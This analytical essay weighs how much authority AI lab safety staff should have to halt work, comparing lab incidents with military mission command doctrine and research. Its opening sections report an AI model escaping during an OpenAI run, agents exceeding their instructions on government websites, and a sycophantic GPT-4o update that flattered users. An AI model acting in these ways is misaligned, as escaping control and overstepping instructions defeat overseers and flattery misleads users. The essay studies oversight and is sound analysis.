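Lack of permission is an unlikely explanation, because OpenAI already expects the people who receive such alerts to stop the run. The person who acknowledged this alert may have assumed that the automatic shutdown had worked. Perhaps nobody could quickly stop the run by hand, or the people on duty hesitated to discard expensive work. More latitude would help only if they hesitated for fear of exceeding their authority. If the problem was a mistaken assumption or the lack of a quick manual stop, the remedy is a switch that works and a screen that shows whether the run has stopped.

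OpenAI's *Control Room* describes such a switch, a central system that tracks every job in which a model runs on the company's research computers and stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If Control Room itself fails, the models stop too, whereas the breakdown in September led to two and a half more hours of running. With a switch that fast, almost all of the remaining delay is the time people take to notice an alert, understand it and decide whether to intervene.

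The September run shows that a company can give front-line staff clear authority to stop something and still fail to stop it in time. One slow halt doesn't show how often these teams act in time, though. Measuring that would require a count of all top-priority alerts, including those that engineers handled quickly and correctly and nobody wrote about.

### The second pause

The teams had authority over the activity that set off the alert, but stopping everything else took longer. On Friday 25 September, five days after the escape, OpenAI paused training of its latest models, tests of its most capable models, and any use of those most capable models with tools. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that the security upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

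OpenAI had restarted its large training run on 28 August, 23 days before the escape. The model that escaped may have had nothing to do with that run, so the restart may have been sound. But the company had spent weeks and a great deal of money making its training systems secure enough to resume work, and had judged them ready too early. The people who made that judgment worked for the company that was paying for the delay, though an independent reviewer might have made the same mistake.

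The company's reasons for the second pause are also hard to separate. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed a different problem. Over the summer, its agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had gone beyond their instructions while gathering information from federal websites. Lawmakers and outside experts were already pressing the company to slow down. An executive who cared only about OpenAI's reputation might also have paused training that Friday, so the timing doesn't show how much the safety staff's views influenced the decision.

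OpenAI set a condition for resuming but no date. It would restart "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and it expected to have to pause again in future. Under a time-limited hold, whoever wants the work to stay stopped has to make the case again when the time runs out, whereas this pause lasted until someone decided that the safeguards were ready. That is the safer default, but leadership could end the pause whenever it declared itself confident. OpenAI did, however, abandon the training of the model that had escaped, a loss that resuming work would not recover, and planned a fresh run with better alignment.

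Anthropic's pause on general releases in November, which its chief executive announced, was also leadership's decision. The public accounts of these three pauses do not describe a safety researcher stopping a launch or a training programme over leadership's objection. Researchers and executives may have agreed, or their disagreements may have stayed private. The cases in which someone is known to have objected are older.

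### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them even when they said something foolish or worrying. *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, an essay on an online forum, traces the fault to training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that praise them.

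A week after the launch, OpenAI published an account saying that some of its expert testers, who try out models by hand, had reported beforehand that the update's behaviour felt slightly off. They had not identified the problem as sycophancy, and OpenAI's launch checks did not test for it. The standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who had tried the update liked it. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of the testers' impressions alone but decided to launch, which it later called the wrong decision.

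The testers had the right to be heard, and someone weighed their view and rejected it. OpenAI's account doesn't name that person. The Preparedness Framework didn't help the testers because it covers severe harms, such as those from biological weapons and cyberattacks, but not a chatbot's flattery.

OpenAI moved fast once the update was out. By Sunday 27 April it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The update was live for about four days in a product that hundreds of millions of people used. The forum essay argues that GPT-4o appears to have contributed to users' delusions and suicides even after the rollback. That claim is about the model as a whole, and if it is right, withdrawing one update left much of the problem in place.

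People remember the OpenAI testers' bad feeling about this update because it turned out to be right, so it doesn't show that testers should be able to stop a launch on a feeling alone. The testers may have had similar doubts about a dozen other updates that did no harm, and there is no public count of such cases. If only one such feeling in ten pointed to a real fault, a rule that stopped every launch on a tester's hunch would produce nine false alarms for each faulty release it prevented.

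Even on those odds, a short delay could have been worthwhile. By the earlier formula, with *p* at 10 per cent, waiting makes sense if the harm would be more than ten times as bad as the delay. Few users were waiting for the update, so delaying it by a few days would have done very little harm. In three days the testers could have tried to say what bothered them, and someone could have written a test for it. A feeling would have been weak grounds for a veto, but a three-day hold would have taken less time than the company then spent launching the update and withdrawing it.

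OpenAI changed its rules in response. It promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was a tester's impression and the measurements looked good. This gave future testers better grounds to object, but not the power to decide whether a model launched.

### Microsoft's test in India

A company can release a model before its safety reviewers have had a chance to object. In late 2022, Microsoft gave some users of its Bing search engine in India access to an early version of GPT-4 before Microsoft and OpenAI's joint Deployment Safety Board had reviewed it.

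Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case public in June 2024. He told Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval, and that the board learned of the tests from reports of Bing behaving strangely but did nothing to prevent a wider launch. Microsoft first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model, then conceded that they had used an early version of what became GPT-4 and that the joint board had not reviewed them beforehand.

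OpenAI's directors, who sat above the joint board, did not know about the test, although Microsoft's staff and at least some people at OpenAI did. Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that an OpenAI employee told one of the directors about it in a hallway, after a six-hour board meeting in which nobody had mentioned it. Hagey also reported that Altman had told the directors that the joint board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. When Toner asked for the paperwork, she found that the joint board had approved only one.

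The joint board's formal power was among the strongest a safety body has had at a leading lab, since a model above the threshold needed its approval. But Microsoft had a copy of the model and could run it without asking. An approval requirement stops a launch only if something blocks unapproved launches, such as an engineer who refuses to switch the model on without approval. The directors could have objected to Microsoft or demanded an explanation from Altman, but only after someone told them, and by then people in India had been using the model.

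This case supports only limited conclusions. The test was small, and Microsoft might have argued that it didn't count as a deployment, because the two companies had not published the joint board's rules. Much of the account comes from people who had fallen out with OpenAI's leadership, although Microsoft's reversal supports the central fact. There is no sign that the test seriously hurt anyone, and the joint board might well have approved it after a review.

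### The board and the chief executive

On Friday 17 November 2023 OpenAI's directors used their greatest power and dismissed Altman. Four of the six voted for the dismissal: Toner, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, who was also the company's chief scientist. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. In its public statement, the board gave one reason, that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it.

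They had been collecting evidence for some weeks. In a 2025 deposition, Sutskever described a 52-page memo he had written for the independent directors, drawing heavily on material from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. In one episode, according to Hagey, Altman had told Murati that OpenAI's lawyers thought a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need the joint board's review, but the company's top lawyer did not confirm this when she checked with him. Hardly anyone outside this small group knew what the directors knew. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the dismissal minutes before the public did.

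Nobody seriously disputed that the directors had the legal right to act, but they lacked support from almost everyone whose work or money the company needed. Brockman resigned the same day. By Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any staff who wanted to follow them, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave. Sutskever signed it too. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Late on Tuesday 21 November, the company announced that Altman would return under a new board. Of the directors who had voted to dismiss him, only D'Angelo stayed.

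The record does not clearly support the common view that this was a case of safety losing to money. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events for the new board and concluded in March 2024 that the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. It found that trust between the directors and Altman had broken down, and that the directors had been entitled to dismiss him, although his conduct did not require it. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. Toner has since said that Altman gave the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on several occasions. The two accounts are compatible, because directors who can't trust what a chief executive tells them about safety reviews have a safety problem even if no particular model worries them.

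The dismissal is therefore poor evidence about what would happen if a board stopped a release. A delayed model would not have ended the share sale or driven the staff to Microsoft, and employees who would leave with a popular chief executive might accept a late launch. The directors also explained very little. They accused him of dishonesty without giving examples, and staff had to decide whether to believe them or a leader they knew. A board that halted a model could at least publish the test result that worried it.

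The directors could also have started with a smaller step, such as ordering an outside review of the approvals Altman had described to them or blocking the release of GPT-4 Turbo until the joint board had examined it. Either step would have tested whether the company would obey them while they could still threaten to dismiss Altman. Instead, they dismissed him first, and when the staff refused to accept it, they had no stronger power to use.

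## What do mission command and commander's intent require?

Under mission command, the US Army's approach to delegating decisions, a superior states the purpose and the limits, and the subordinate chooses the means. Armies have argued for two centuries about what a junior officer may do when a plan collapses. An infantry lieutenant may not be able to wait for new orders, because the radio is dead or the opportunity will soon be gone. The testers who disliked the GPT-4o update, by contrast, could report their doubts and wait for someone senior to decide.

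### From Prussia to the US Army

On 14 October 1806 Napoleon routed the Prussian army at Jena. *Initiative Within the Philosophy of Auftragstaktik* (Sonnenberger, 2015) contrasts French marshals who acted on their own initiative, one of them without orders, with Prussian infantry who halted to form a parade-ground line within range of French skirmishers. The defeat discredited the old generals and let reformers led by Gerhard von Scharnhorst and August von Gneisenau build a trained staff corps and encourage officers to think for themselves.

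Prussia's drill regulations of 1847 returned to mechanical formations, and Stahel's *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)* dates the real beginning of mission command to 1858. That year Prince William, the regent, told his generals to oppose premature interference in subordinates' work because it kept officers from learning independence. Helmuth von Moltke, the acting chief of staff, was also appalled by the amount of paper in that year's staff war games, and said that an order should contain only what the subordinate cannot work out alone. The Strategy Bridge's *The Language of Mission Command and the Necessity of an Historical Approach* treats this as the first statement of the system. Moltke's instructions of 1869 added that the higher the authority, the shorter and more general its orders should be.

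Many Prussian officers, known as "normal-tacticians", disagreed. They wanted binding standard procedures because they feared that a large infantry attack would fall apart if every officer improvised. The 1888 regulations rejected this view, and in the 1890s German military writers began to call the new approach *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission tactics". By 1906 the regulations obliged an officer to disobey or alter an order that events had made obsolete, report doing so, and bear full responsibility.

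The US Army adopted the idea piecemeal. Patterson (1995), in *Commander's Intent*, finds that as early as 1905 American doctrine included the practice of telling subordinates what the commander intends. Bickers, in *Adopting Mission Command*, dates mission command to 1982, when the Army adopted the AirLand Battle doctrine. After 2012 the Army used the term "mission command" for so many things that its leaders disagreed about how to apply it. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) narrowed the term again, to an approach to command in which subordinates make as many of the decisions as the situation allows.

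### Seven principles

The 2019 manual lists seven principles, and each asks something of both sides.

| Principle | What the superior must do | What the subordinate must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competence | Train people, keep judging what they can handle, and delegate accordingly | Master the job and go on studying it |
| Mutual trust | Support subordinates' decisions and live with the outcome | Earn trust through competent work and good judgement |
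| Shared understanding | Pass information as far down as possible and listen to people who disagree | Speak frankly, even to contradict someone of higher rank |
| Commander's intent | Write a brief statement of the purpose and the result wanted | Know the intent two levels up and judge choices against it |
| Mission orders | Set the task, explain why it matters and supply the means | Work out how to do it |
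| Disciplined initiative | Accept honest mistakes in training, so that people learn to decide | Follow the plan while it fits, act when it doesn't, and report |
| Risk acceptance | Decide how much risk the aim is worth, without waiting for perfect information | Act despite uncertainty, but don't gamble |

Under the manual, subordinates are "required, not just permitted" to use their judgement when orders no longer apply, so an officer who watches a plan fail and waits for instructions has neglected a duty.

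Superiors who delegate authority remain accountable for what their subordinates do with it. That is a good reason to choose people carefully and check on them, but it also tempts nervous commanders to delegate nothing. The U.S. Air Force's *Mission Command* (2023) warns that commanders who expect blame for things beyond their control will protect themselves by taking back authority.

### What a statement of intent contains

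Commanders write their own intent, even if the staff writes the rest of the order, and deliver it in person when they can. It should be a brief paragraph that soldiers two levels down can remember. It usually covers what the operation contributes to the larger campaign (its purpose), the key tasks the force as a whole must carry out, and the conditions that should exist when the operation is over (the end state).

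The manual's example is a letter Ulysses S. Grant sent to William T. Sherman in April 1864, during the American Civil War. Grant's purpose was to make all the Union armies work together. Sherman's tasks were to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army, push as far as he could into enemy country and damage the resources that supported the war. These tasks implied an end state in which Johnston had no army able to fight and far fewer resources remained to supply another. Grant left the method to Sherman but asked to see his plan as early as possible.

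Sherman sent it six days later and restated the purpose in his own words. He would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or Nathaniel Banks, another Union general. If Johnston had then slipped away to join the fight against Grant, Sherman would have gone after him, because he knew why he was there. Had his orders been only to capture a town, he might have kept marching towards it.

An intent can be even shorter if the people receiving it know their work. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the crews of seven US Air Force helicopters flew rescue missions for a week on the order "go help Americans". The order gave a purpose but no tasks or end state, and the crews worked out the rest from experience.

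The intent must also help a subordinate judge when to depart from the plan, because the plan's assumptions may fail. In the German army, the test is whether the situation has changed fundamentally. Sonnenberger explains that the subordinate must ask whether the commander would still have given the same mission if they had foreseen the change. The matter must also be too urgent to wait for the commander's decision, or the commander must be out of reach.

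The U.S. Army has a similar rule. A subordinate who has time should call the commander before departing from an order. One who can't get through, or who would lose the opportunity by waiting, must depart from the order. If in doubt, the subordinate should act, provided the action serves the commander's intent. The subordinate must also weigh the benefit against the risk of disrupting coordination with other units.

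These conditions are worth settling before the battle. Sonnenberger observes that in many historical cases, people could judge a departure from orders only by whether it had worked. An officer who expects to be judged this way has a strong reason to obey a useless order, since departing from it might fail and obeying it provides an excuse.

### The limits on a subordinate's freedom

Commanders set limits in advance on what units do through control measures, such as standing procedures, checkpoints or lines on a map. The most important is the boundary of a unit's area, within which the unit's commander may operate freely, subject to any constraints in the order. Rules of engagement, which govern when soldiers may use force, apply wherever the unit is, and commanders at every level must ensure that their soldiers follow them.

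Some operations leave very little room for initiative. In May 1940, German forces heading for France had to cross the Ardennes forest on a few roads and to a precise timetable. Some commanders found their assigned routes too restrictive and disregarded the plan. On the second morning, General Ewald von Kleist blamed the resulting problems on independent decisions by junior leaders and threatened offenders with death if matters got worse. Days later, the army needed its officers to use their initiative to cross the river Meuse as fast as possible.

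Commanders choose most of the decisions they keep for themselves, but the manual forbids them to delegate a few, including the intent, the mission statement and the list of information they most need. A headquarters can also keep a check on plans that it lets others write. In the Gulf War of 1991, Brigadier General Lee Downer's air wing in Turkey had three tasks: attack Iraq's northern air bases, tie down Iraqi troops near the Turkish border, and strike nuclear, biological and chemical sites. Downer decided how to do them, and his wing flew 50 to 60 combat sorties a day. The headquarters above him kept authority over the wing's plans and occasionally gave the wing a specific job.

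Subordinates must report some events at once. The commander lists the facts that upcoming decisions depend on, and keeps the list short so that people remember it. The manual adds "exceptional information", which is news that would have been on the list if anyone had thought of it. A subordinate who is unsure whether something qualifies should report it. But demanding complete information does harm, because people who must account for every detail rarely want to take the initiative.

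For everything else, subordinates report what they intend to do, then do it unless the commander specifically refuses. The commander's silence counts as permission, much as a pause is the default under OpenAI's 30-minute rule.

### Should it be the default?

Some critics within the profession accept mission command as one good way to command but object to making it the default. Hill and Niemi (2017), in *The Trouble with Mission Command*, argue that the Army starts by assuming authority should move down, when it should first ask who understands the situation best. That person may be a battalion commander at the front or a staff officer far from the battle.

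Under their alternative, "flexive command", the level of control depends on the circumstances. Subordinates make more of the decisions when speed is essential, communications are poor, local details are hard to report, or there are many operations at once. Superiors make more of them when failure could have grave political consequences, the problem is difficult, lessons are expensive, or there are few operations to supervise.

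Hill and Niemi point out that the Macedonian phalanx and the Roman maniple depended on keeping formation, so independent decisions by the soldiers in them would have been disastrous. Technology now lets distant commanders see and hear much of a battle, and detect electronic signals that no soldier can perceive unaided. When the Apollo 13 crew needed an improvised air filter, they had to call on engineers on the ground. They add that good judgement is rare, so delegating to every officer means delegating to mediocre ones. Hill and Niemi answer the argument that officers resent micromanagement by saying that "defeat and death are even worse for morale".

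The Army's manual, published two years later, concedes much of this. It recommends decentralised execution only where "appropriate to the situation", and its reasons for tighter control include high risk, legal or ethical ambiguity, and weak training or trust. The U.S. Air Force explicitly excludes nuclear and some space and cyberspace operations from mission command, because they require uniformity and mission command leaves room for mistakes.

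People still disagree about which level of command should decide by default when the circumstances don't settle the matter. The best argument for a low level is that initiative is a habit. Officers who have asked permission for everything in peacetime are unlikely to stop when the radio fails, so the manual calls for them to practise initiative in barracks and on exercises. They would get little practice in an army that moved decisions up the chain of command whenever communications were good.

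Central control has also failed. During Operation Linebacker II over North Vietnam, planners in Omaha, Nebraska, sent B-52 bombers to attack Hanoi repeatedly from the same direction and at the same altitude. The planners disregarded what returning crews told them, and 24 bombers were shot down or damaged during the campaign. Hill and Niemi could fairly answer that their rule would have given the crews more say, since the crews understood the defences better. The case counts against distant planners who won't listen, but it doesn't show that lower ranks should have authority by default.

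In *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, Jensen and Kwon (2025) respond to the point about technology by arguing that they expect AI to strengthen mission command. They expect soldiers to one day express their intent to groups of autonomous machines as well as to people. But the article mainly proposes how to train the Army, and it offers no evidence that a distant commander with good data would decide worse than someone on the spot.

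By Hill and Niemi's criteria, fairly senior people in a lab should decide whether to launch a model, because launches are few, the stakes are large, and the people involved can easily reach each other. By the same criteria, whoever is on duty should handle alerts under OpenAI's 30-minute rule. Mission command therefore suits the engineers who receive these alerts better than it suits the evaluator with the leaky toxin filter.

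### Freedom to act and freedom to stop others

Grant gave Sherman latitude to pursue a goal they shared, whereas a safety team asks for latitude to stop colleagues from doing what leadership wants. Mission command only partly supports that request, because it assumes that the superior would approve of the subordinate's decision given the same information. An officer may depart from an order when the commander is out of reach or circumstances have changed since the order was given.

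An evaluator can usually reach the chief executive, who may know everything the evaluator knows and still decide to launch. Mission command gives the evaluator no authority to override that decision, because a commander who knows the facts and refuses permission has settled the question, at least until the facts change.

The German lieutenant general Hans von Sponeck tested that exception in the Crimea in December 1941. He was defending the Kerch peninsula against Soviet landings and twice asked to pull back. His superior, Erich von Manstein, refused both times. On 29 December the Soviets began landing four more divisions at Feodosia, where they could cut Sponeck off. Sponeck broke off the battle and informed Manstein, who ordered him to stop the withdrawal, but the order never reached Sponeck's command post.

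A tribunal under Hermann Göring sentenced Sponeck to death. Hitler reduced the sentence to six years in prison, but Heinrich Himmler had him killed in 1944. Sponeck's lawyer had argued that the situation had changed since Manstein's refusal and that the withdrawal still served Manstein's general plan. Sonnenberger considers the decision militarily sound, and the German manual of 1933 allowed a commander to break contact to avoid defeat. The trial was political, and a Nazi court does not show how a company would treat its staff, but the manual's permission did not protect Sponeck. An evaluator could also use the lawyer's argument to reopen a rejected objection, on the grounds that something important has changed since leadership said no.

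Military doctrine also leans towards action. Under the US Army's field regulations of 1941, inaction deserved harsher censure than an honest error of judgement, and the German regulations of 1906 were much the same. In a lab, this rule could support either side. An evaluator who holds a launch is acting on a threat, but an executive would call the delay inaction and cite the same rule for going ahead. A lab therefore has to decide whether it would rather err by delaying or by releasing, and the answer may differ between a hosted model and published weights.

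The principles of competence and shared understanding apply to AI labs with little change. Anyone who can stop a launch should be good at judging danger and know about the other safeguards and the downsides of delay. Mission orders suit testing, since leadership can name the dangers it wants investigated and let the testers choose the methods. The duty to report exceptional information is at least as useful in a lab as in an army, because a board can't act on findings it hasn't heard about.

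The commander's intent needs to come from the board or someone else above the chief executive. If the chief executive writes and interprets it, the safety team can only help carry out what the chief executive already wants. To support a hold that leadership opposes, the intent has to bind leadership too. It should state both what the company hopes to achieve and which harms it will not risk. The team's initiative needs narrower conditions, because even a mistaken hold interrupts other people's work.

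Evaluators have a harder time earning trust through decisions to stop a release. Commanders give more authority to people whose decisions have turned out well, but the benefit of a justified hold may be hard to see. If the lab repairs the filter and nobody is poisoned, nobody can be sure that anyone would have been without the repair. A false alarm visibly results in a missed release date and annoyed customers. If leadership gives authority only to evaluators it has come to trust, it may end up favouring those who seldom object.

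Risk acceptance needs the largest change when applied to an AI lab. In the manual, commanders weigh risks to their own force and mission against the expected gain, and under Air Force doctrine, subordinates may not accept more risk than their superior allows. In a lab, much of the risk falls on outsiders who never agreed to it. A safety team therefore needs the authority to refuse, at least temporarily, risks that its superiors are willing to take.

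## What do studies of armed forces show about decentralised decisions?

Armies adopted mission command largely because German armies had won battles with it. Those victories are weak evidence, because an army can win through numbers, luck or its opponent's mistakes, and nobody can refight a battle with different people making the decisions. Historians and social scientists have looked for better evidence by comparing armies, running laboratory games and surveying officers. Their work gives decent support for delegating urgent, local decisions, but not for delegating as much as possible.

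### Comparing armies

The Israeli historian Martin van Creveld made the best-known case for delegation in *Command in War* (1985), which covers warfare from the Stone Age to Vietnam. He argued that an organisation with too little information for its task can either process more, by adding channels and enlarging its headquarters, or need less, by splitting the task into parts that separate units handle semi-independently. He thought the second approach superior in virtually every case. According to *Command in War worth another look* (Archambault, 2015), an American officer's summary of the book, technology made little difference by itself. More information led to more specialised staffs, which drew decisions towards the centre, and successful commanders resisted this.

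Van Creveld wrote that decentralised command requires units with enough resources to act alone, regular reports in both directions, and a headquarters that looks for information as well as receiving it. A lab could meet these conditions for testing by assigning the cyberattack and biological weapons tests to separate teams. A launch decision is harder to split because everyone is deciding about the same model on the same date. Van Creveld also chose which campaigns to study, so his cases can't show how often commanders delegated and lost.

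Israel offers a closer comparison, because its army fought Egypt in the Sinai desert twice and delegated less the second time. *Beyond Auftragstaktik* (Lythgoe, 2020) describes how the Israelis adopted German tactics in the 1950s and delegated even more than the Germans had. In the Suez war of 1956, brigades fought almost independently, with little more than a mission and the commander's intent. Some did well, but the brigades did not support one another and often fired on their own side. Israeli commanders decided they had delegated too much. In 1967 senior headquarters coordinated the brigades, and Israel won decisively.

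The new command system doesn't fully explain Israel's success, since the Israeli air force destroyed most of Egypt's aircraft on the first morning. The degree of control also varied between divisions. One division improvised until its battle barely resembled the plan, while another made a closely controlled attack on a fortified position, and both succeeded.

Lythgoe finds a similar mixture in the German crossing of the Meuse in May 1940. Friedrich Kirchner's division pushed deep into French territory overnight without orders, which left it exposed and without tanks. The next morning his superior, Heinz Guderian, rushed a tank regiment across the river, and it reached a decisive ridge just before the French. Kirchner's initiative succeeded partly because Guderian could see the danger and move other units. Lythgoe adds that a commander's intent becomes outdated because it depends on a forecast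 of events. People who agreed at first may understand the situation differently a few days later unless they talk again.

Shamir (2011), in *Transforming command*, examined why the American, British and Israeli armies found mission command hard to adopt. The Americans turned to it after defeat in Vietnam, the British after a hard-fought victory in the Falklands, and the Israelis after disappointing performances in 1973 and later in Lebanon. But an army inevitably adapts a borrowed way of commanding to its own habits, and Shamir traces the American habits to corporate management. Field, in *Review Essay*, reports that Shamir's remedy includes changes to education, training and personnel policy, so a new manual alone isn't enough. Field also objects that Shamir gives only about 25 pages to how the doctrine fared in recent wars. The book is therefore better evidence about why armies struggled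 to delegate than about whether delegation helped them fight.

The difficulty has lasted. CNA (2022), an American research organisation, interviewed 22 experts on special operations forces, and only six named mission command as those forces' leadership philosophy. CNA calls its results suggestive.

*Explaining Military Effectiveness* (Talmadge, 2011) makes a stricter comparison. It pairs North Vietnam with South Vietnam and Iran with Iraq, because each pair was fairly evenly matched, and judges how well units fought instead of who won. It examines how rulers promoted officers, trained units, distributed command authority and managed information. In the worst cases, rulers promoted for loyalty, restricted training, centralised decisions and discouraged officers from sharing what they knew. Talmadge's later book, *The Dictator's Army*, links these choices to rulers' fear of a coup.

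South Vietnam had about as many people as the North, a similar level of development and enormous American aid, yet most of its army fought poorly. Its leaders handled these four practices better in the 1st Division, which fought about as well as North Vietnamese units. In *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance*, Talmadge describes how Iraqi forces fought much better late in the war with Iran, after Saddam Hussein changed all four practices, but were ineffective again by 1991.

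Comparing one division with the rest of its own army rules out many other explanations, such as ideology or foreign aid. It doesn't isolate the effect of latitude, because the four practices tended to change together. Well-trained units under competent officers might have fought better even if every decision had still come from the capital. Rulers may also have given more latitude to units that were already good.

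The more effective rulers in Talmadge's study kept political control by deciding what the army was for, but let officers in the field decide how to fight. The others centralised command because they feared what officers might do with authority. A chief executive who suspects the safety team of wanting to stop the company's work has a similar reason to make every decision themselves.

### A laboratory test

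Controlled experiments avoid some of these problems, though their stakes are far lower. In ELICIT, a computer game built for research on command, 17 players act as intelligence analysts trying to work out who is planning a fictional terrorist attack, what the target is, and where and when it will happen. The game distributes 68 clues in stages so that nobody can solve the plot alone. In *Hypothesis Testing of Edge Organizations*, Leweling and Nissen (2007) ran 16 sessions with 68 people, mostly graduate students, all of whom had military or government experience.

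In the hierarchy, one leader supervised four team leaders, each responsible for one question about the plot. The software let most players post and read clues only on their own team's screen. In the looser network, which the researchers call an "edge" organisation, nobody was in charge and everyone could use all the screens. Under both arrangements, a player could send a clue directly to anyone.

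Players in the looser networks took about 34 minutes on average to submit an answer, compared with about 44 in the hierarchies. Accuracy was similar, at 0.69 in the looser networks and 0.66 in the hierarchies, where 1 is a perfect answer. But in half the sessions players could also exchange postcards explaining their current theory of the plot, and the results differed sharply between sessions with and without them.

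| Arrangement | Postcards | Who played | Average time | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Looser network | Yes | Two classes studying command | 34 minutes | 0.75 |
| Hierarchy | Yes | The same two classes | 49 minutes | 0.69 |
| Looser network | No | Mainly doctoral students | 36 minutes | 0.61 |
| Hierarchy | No | Mainly students with special operations or intelligence backgrounds | 34 minutes | 0.60 |

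The hierarchy was about as fast as the network in sessions without postcards, but slower in sessions with them, when players in the hierarchy could send postcards only to their immediate superior or subordinates. The postcard sessions are the fairer comparison because the same two classes tried both arrangements. The class that switched from a network to a hierarchy became about 22 minutes slower, and the class that switched the other way became about 15 minutes faster.

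Leweling and Nissen put the probability of a speed difference this large arising by chance at less than one in a thousand. That overstates the certainty, because they treated 210 answers as independent observations, although players in the same session shared clues and delays. The experiment is also better evidence about information than about authority, because everyone could submit an answer under both arrangements, and the main difference was what people could see and whom they could tell. This is a reason for a lab to let evaluators share their interpretations of results freely, even if the chief executive still decides on the launch.

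Looser arrangements did not always do best in related work. Manso replaced the human players with software agents. The better-connected groups shared more awareness of the problem, but an intermediate arrangement called "Coordinated C2" achieved the most for the effort. Brocas and Carrillo (2025), in *Local Signals, Global Stakes*, studied people who shared a goal but had only local, unreliable information. In larger networks with fewer local connections, fewer people agreed on the correct action, and small groups held on to wrong beliefs. *The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence in exploration/exploitation problems* argues that centralised networks can help when a group must abandon an accepted solution for a very different one. A safety team that discovers a new danger may be in that position and need someone central to make other teams drop their assumptions.

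### How much discretion officers report

Surveys can show whether soldiers think they have the latitude they are supposed to have under military doctrine. *2015 Center for Army Leadership Annual Survey of Army Leadership (CASAL)* (Riley, Cavanaugh and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 20,015 uniformed US Army leaders, from sergeants to colonels. About 76 per cent said they could determine how best to do their duties, and 75 per cent said they could learn from honest mistakes. The share who rated their immediate superior as effective at a principle of mission command ranged from 71 to 78 per cent, depending on the principle.

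Army Times' *The Army doesn't know why junior officers are leaving* (2023) is much gloomier. Its author surveyed junior officers who had left or planned to leave, and they cited a lack of autonomy or control more often than any other reason. Both surveys could be accurate, because the official one covers people still serving, with higher ranks tending to answer more favourably, while the unofficial one went to people with a reason to be unhappy.

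The official question also covers only how people do their work, not whether they may decide what to do. A captain might choose how to run a training exercise but have no power to cancel it. According to an opinion article in Task & Purpose, junior leaders have plenty of commander's intent but "zero latitude", because senior leaders have taken away their authority in the name of safety. An evaluator who can choose every test but can't delay a launch is in a similar position.

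Riley and colleagues found more trust in units whose members could make decisions about their own duties. Delegation may create trust, but superiors may also delegate more to people they already trust. Only a third of those surveyed said they received feedback on how well they practised mission command, so many officers may not know whether they delegate enough.

### When senior officers can see everything

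Better data links let a junior officer see more of the battle, which ought to make delegation easier, but they also let a general see what the junior officer is doing. The Strategy Bridge's *U.S. Army Mission Command at a Crossroads* (2019) builds on Shamir's work and argues that a taste for technology and efficiency, and better information at the top, move the Army towards central control. According to the Marine Corps Association's *Decentralized Decision Making*, live drone video and constant communications have given leaders an "insatiable appetite for information". Senior officers now make decisions that belong several levels below them, which leaves subordinates resentful, distrustful and dependent.

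In a 2025 thesis, one of several papers that the U.S. Army has summarised, Major Salvatore Corrado explains how close supervision discourages initiative. When a subordinate's decision differs slightly from what senior officers expected, a senior officer who is watching the data feels compelled to intervene. After enough interventions, trust wears away and subordinates lose the habit of deciding for themselves. The senior officer may then see a subordinate waiting for instructions and conclude that close supervision was necessary all along. In the same collection, Captain Esther Yoon argues that large central staffs also spread responsibility so widely that individuals become afraid of taking risks.

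More data doesn't always make central command faster. According to The Strategy Bridge's *The Myth of Mission Command*, American headquarters took 24 hours to produce the order that assigns aircraft to missions in the Vietnam War, but 72 to 96 hours in the Gulf War of 1991 and over Kosovo in 1999. Better data evidently didn't prevent the delay. The comparison doesn't prove that it caused the delay, because the later air campaigns may have needed more coordination.

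Most of this evidence is officers' observations and arguments. Nobody has tested the effect on trust by giving live video to randomly chosen headquarters and withholding it from others. Some officers expect the opposite effect. Lieutenant Colonel Brough McDonald, another author in the Army's collection, argues that a shared picture of the battle can let subordinates act independently without losing track of one another. Task & Purpose's *4 myths of mission command everyone should reconsider* goes further and argues that local initiative now requires close coordination with other units.

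Builder, Bankes and Nordin, who studied past battles for the research organisation RAND, suggest limiting the essential messages between superiors and subordinates to sharing, checking and correcting the commander's idea of the operation. A lab could adapt this by letting executives see test results but not dispute each one before the evaluator has reached a conclusion. The board would still need a way to learn of serious findings early.

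### The Vincennes and the Black Hawks

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civil and military aircraft shared. Seven minutes later, Captain Will Rogers fired two missiles at what his crew had identified as an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship.

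The ship's own systems had recorded an aircraft that was climbing and sending a civilian identification signal. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US military's investigation, concluded that stress and unconscious distortion of the data might have played a major role. The crew expected an attack and interpreted what they saw accordingly. Their training had not prepared them to handle the correct information under that pressure.

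Rogers had the authority to fire in self-defence. The Navy had good reason to want captains to use it, since an Iraqi missile had killed 37 sailors aboard the USS Stark the year before. Rogers still told his superior what he intended to do, and the superior agreed, provided that Rogers warned the aircraft first. The superior's approval was no protection because he relied on the ship's own mistaken account. A second signature at a lab would be just as weak if the second person to sign saw only the summary that had persuaded the first.

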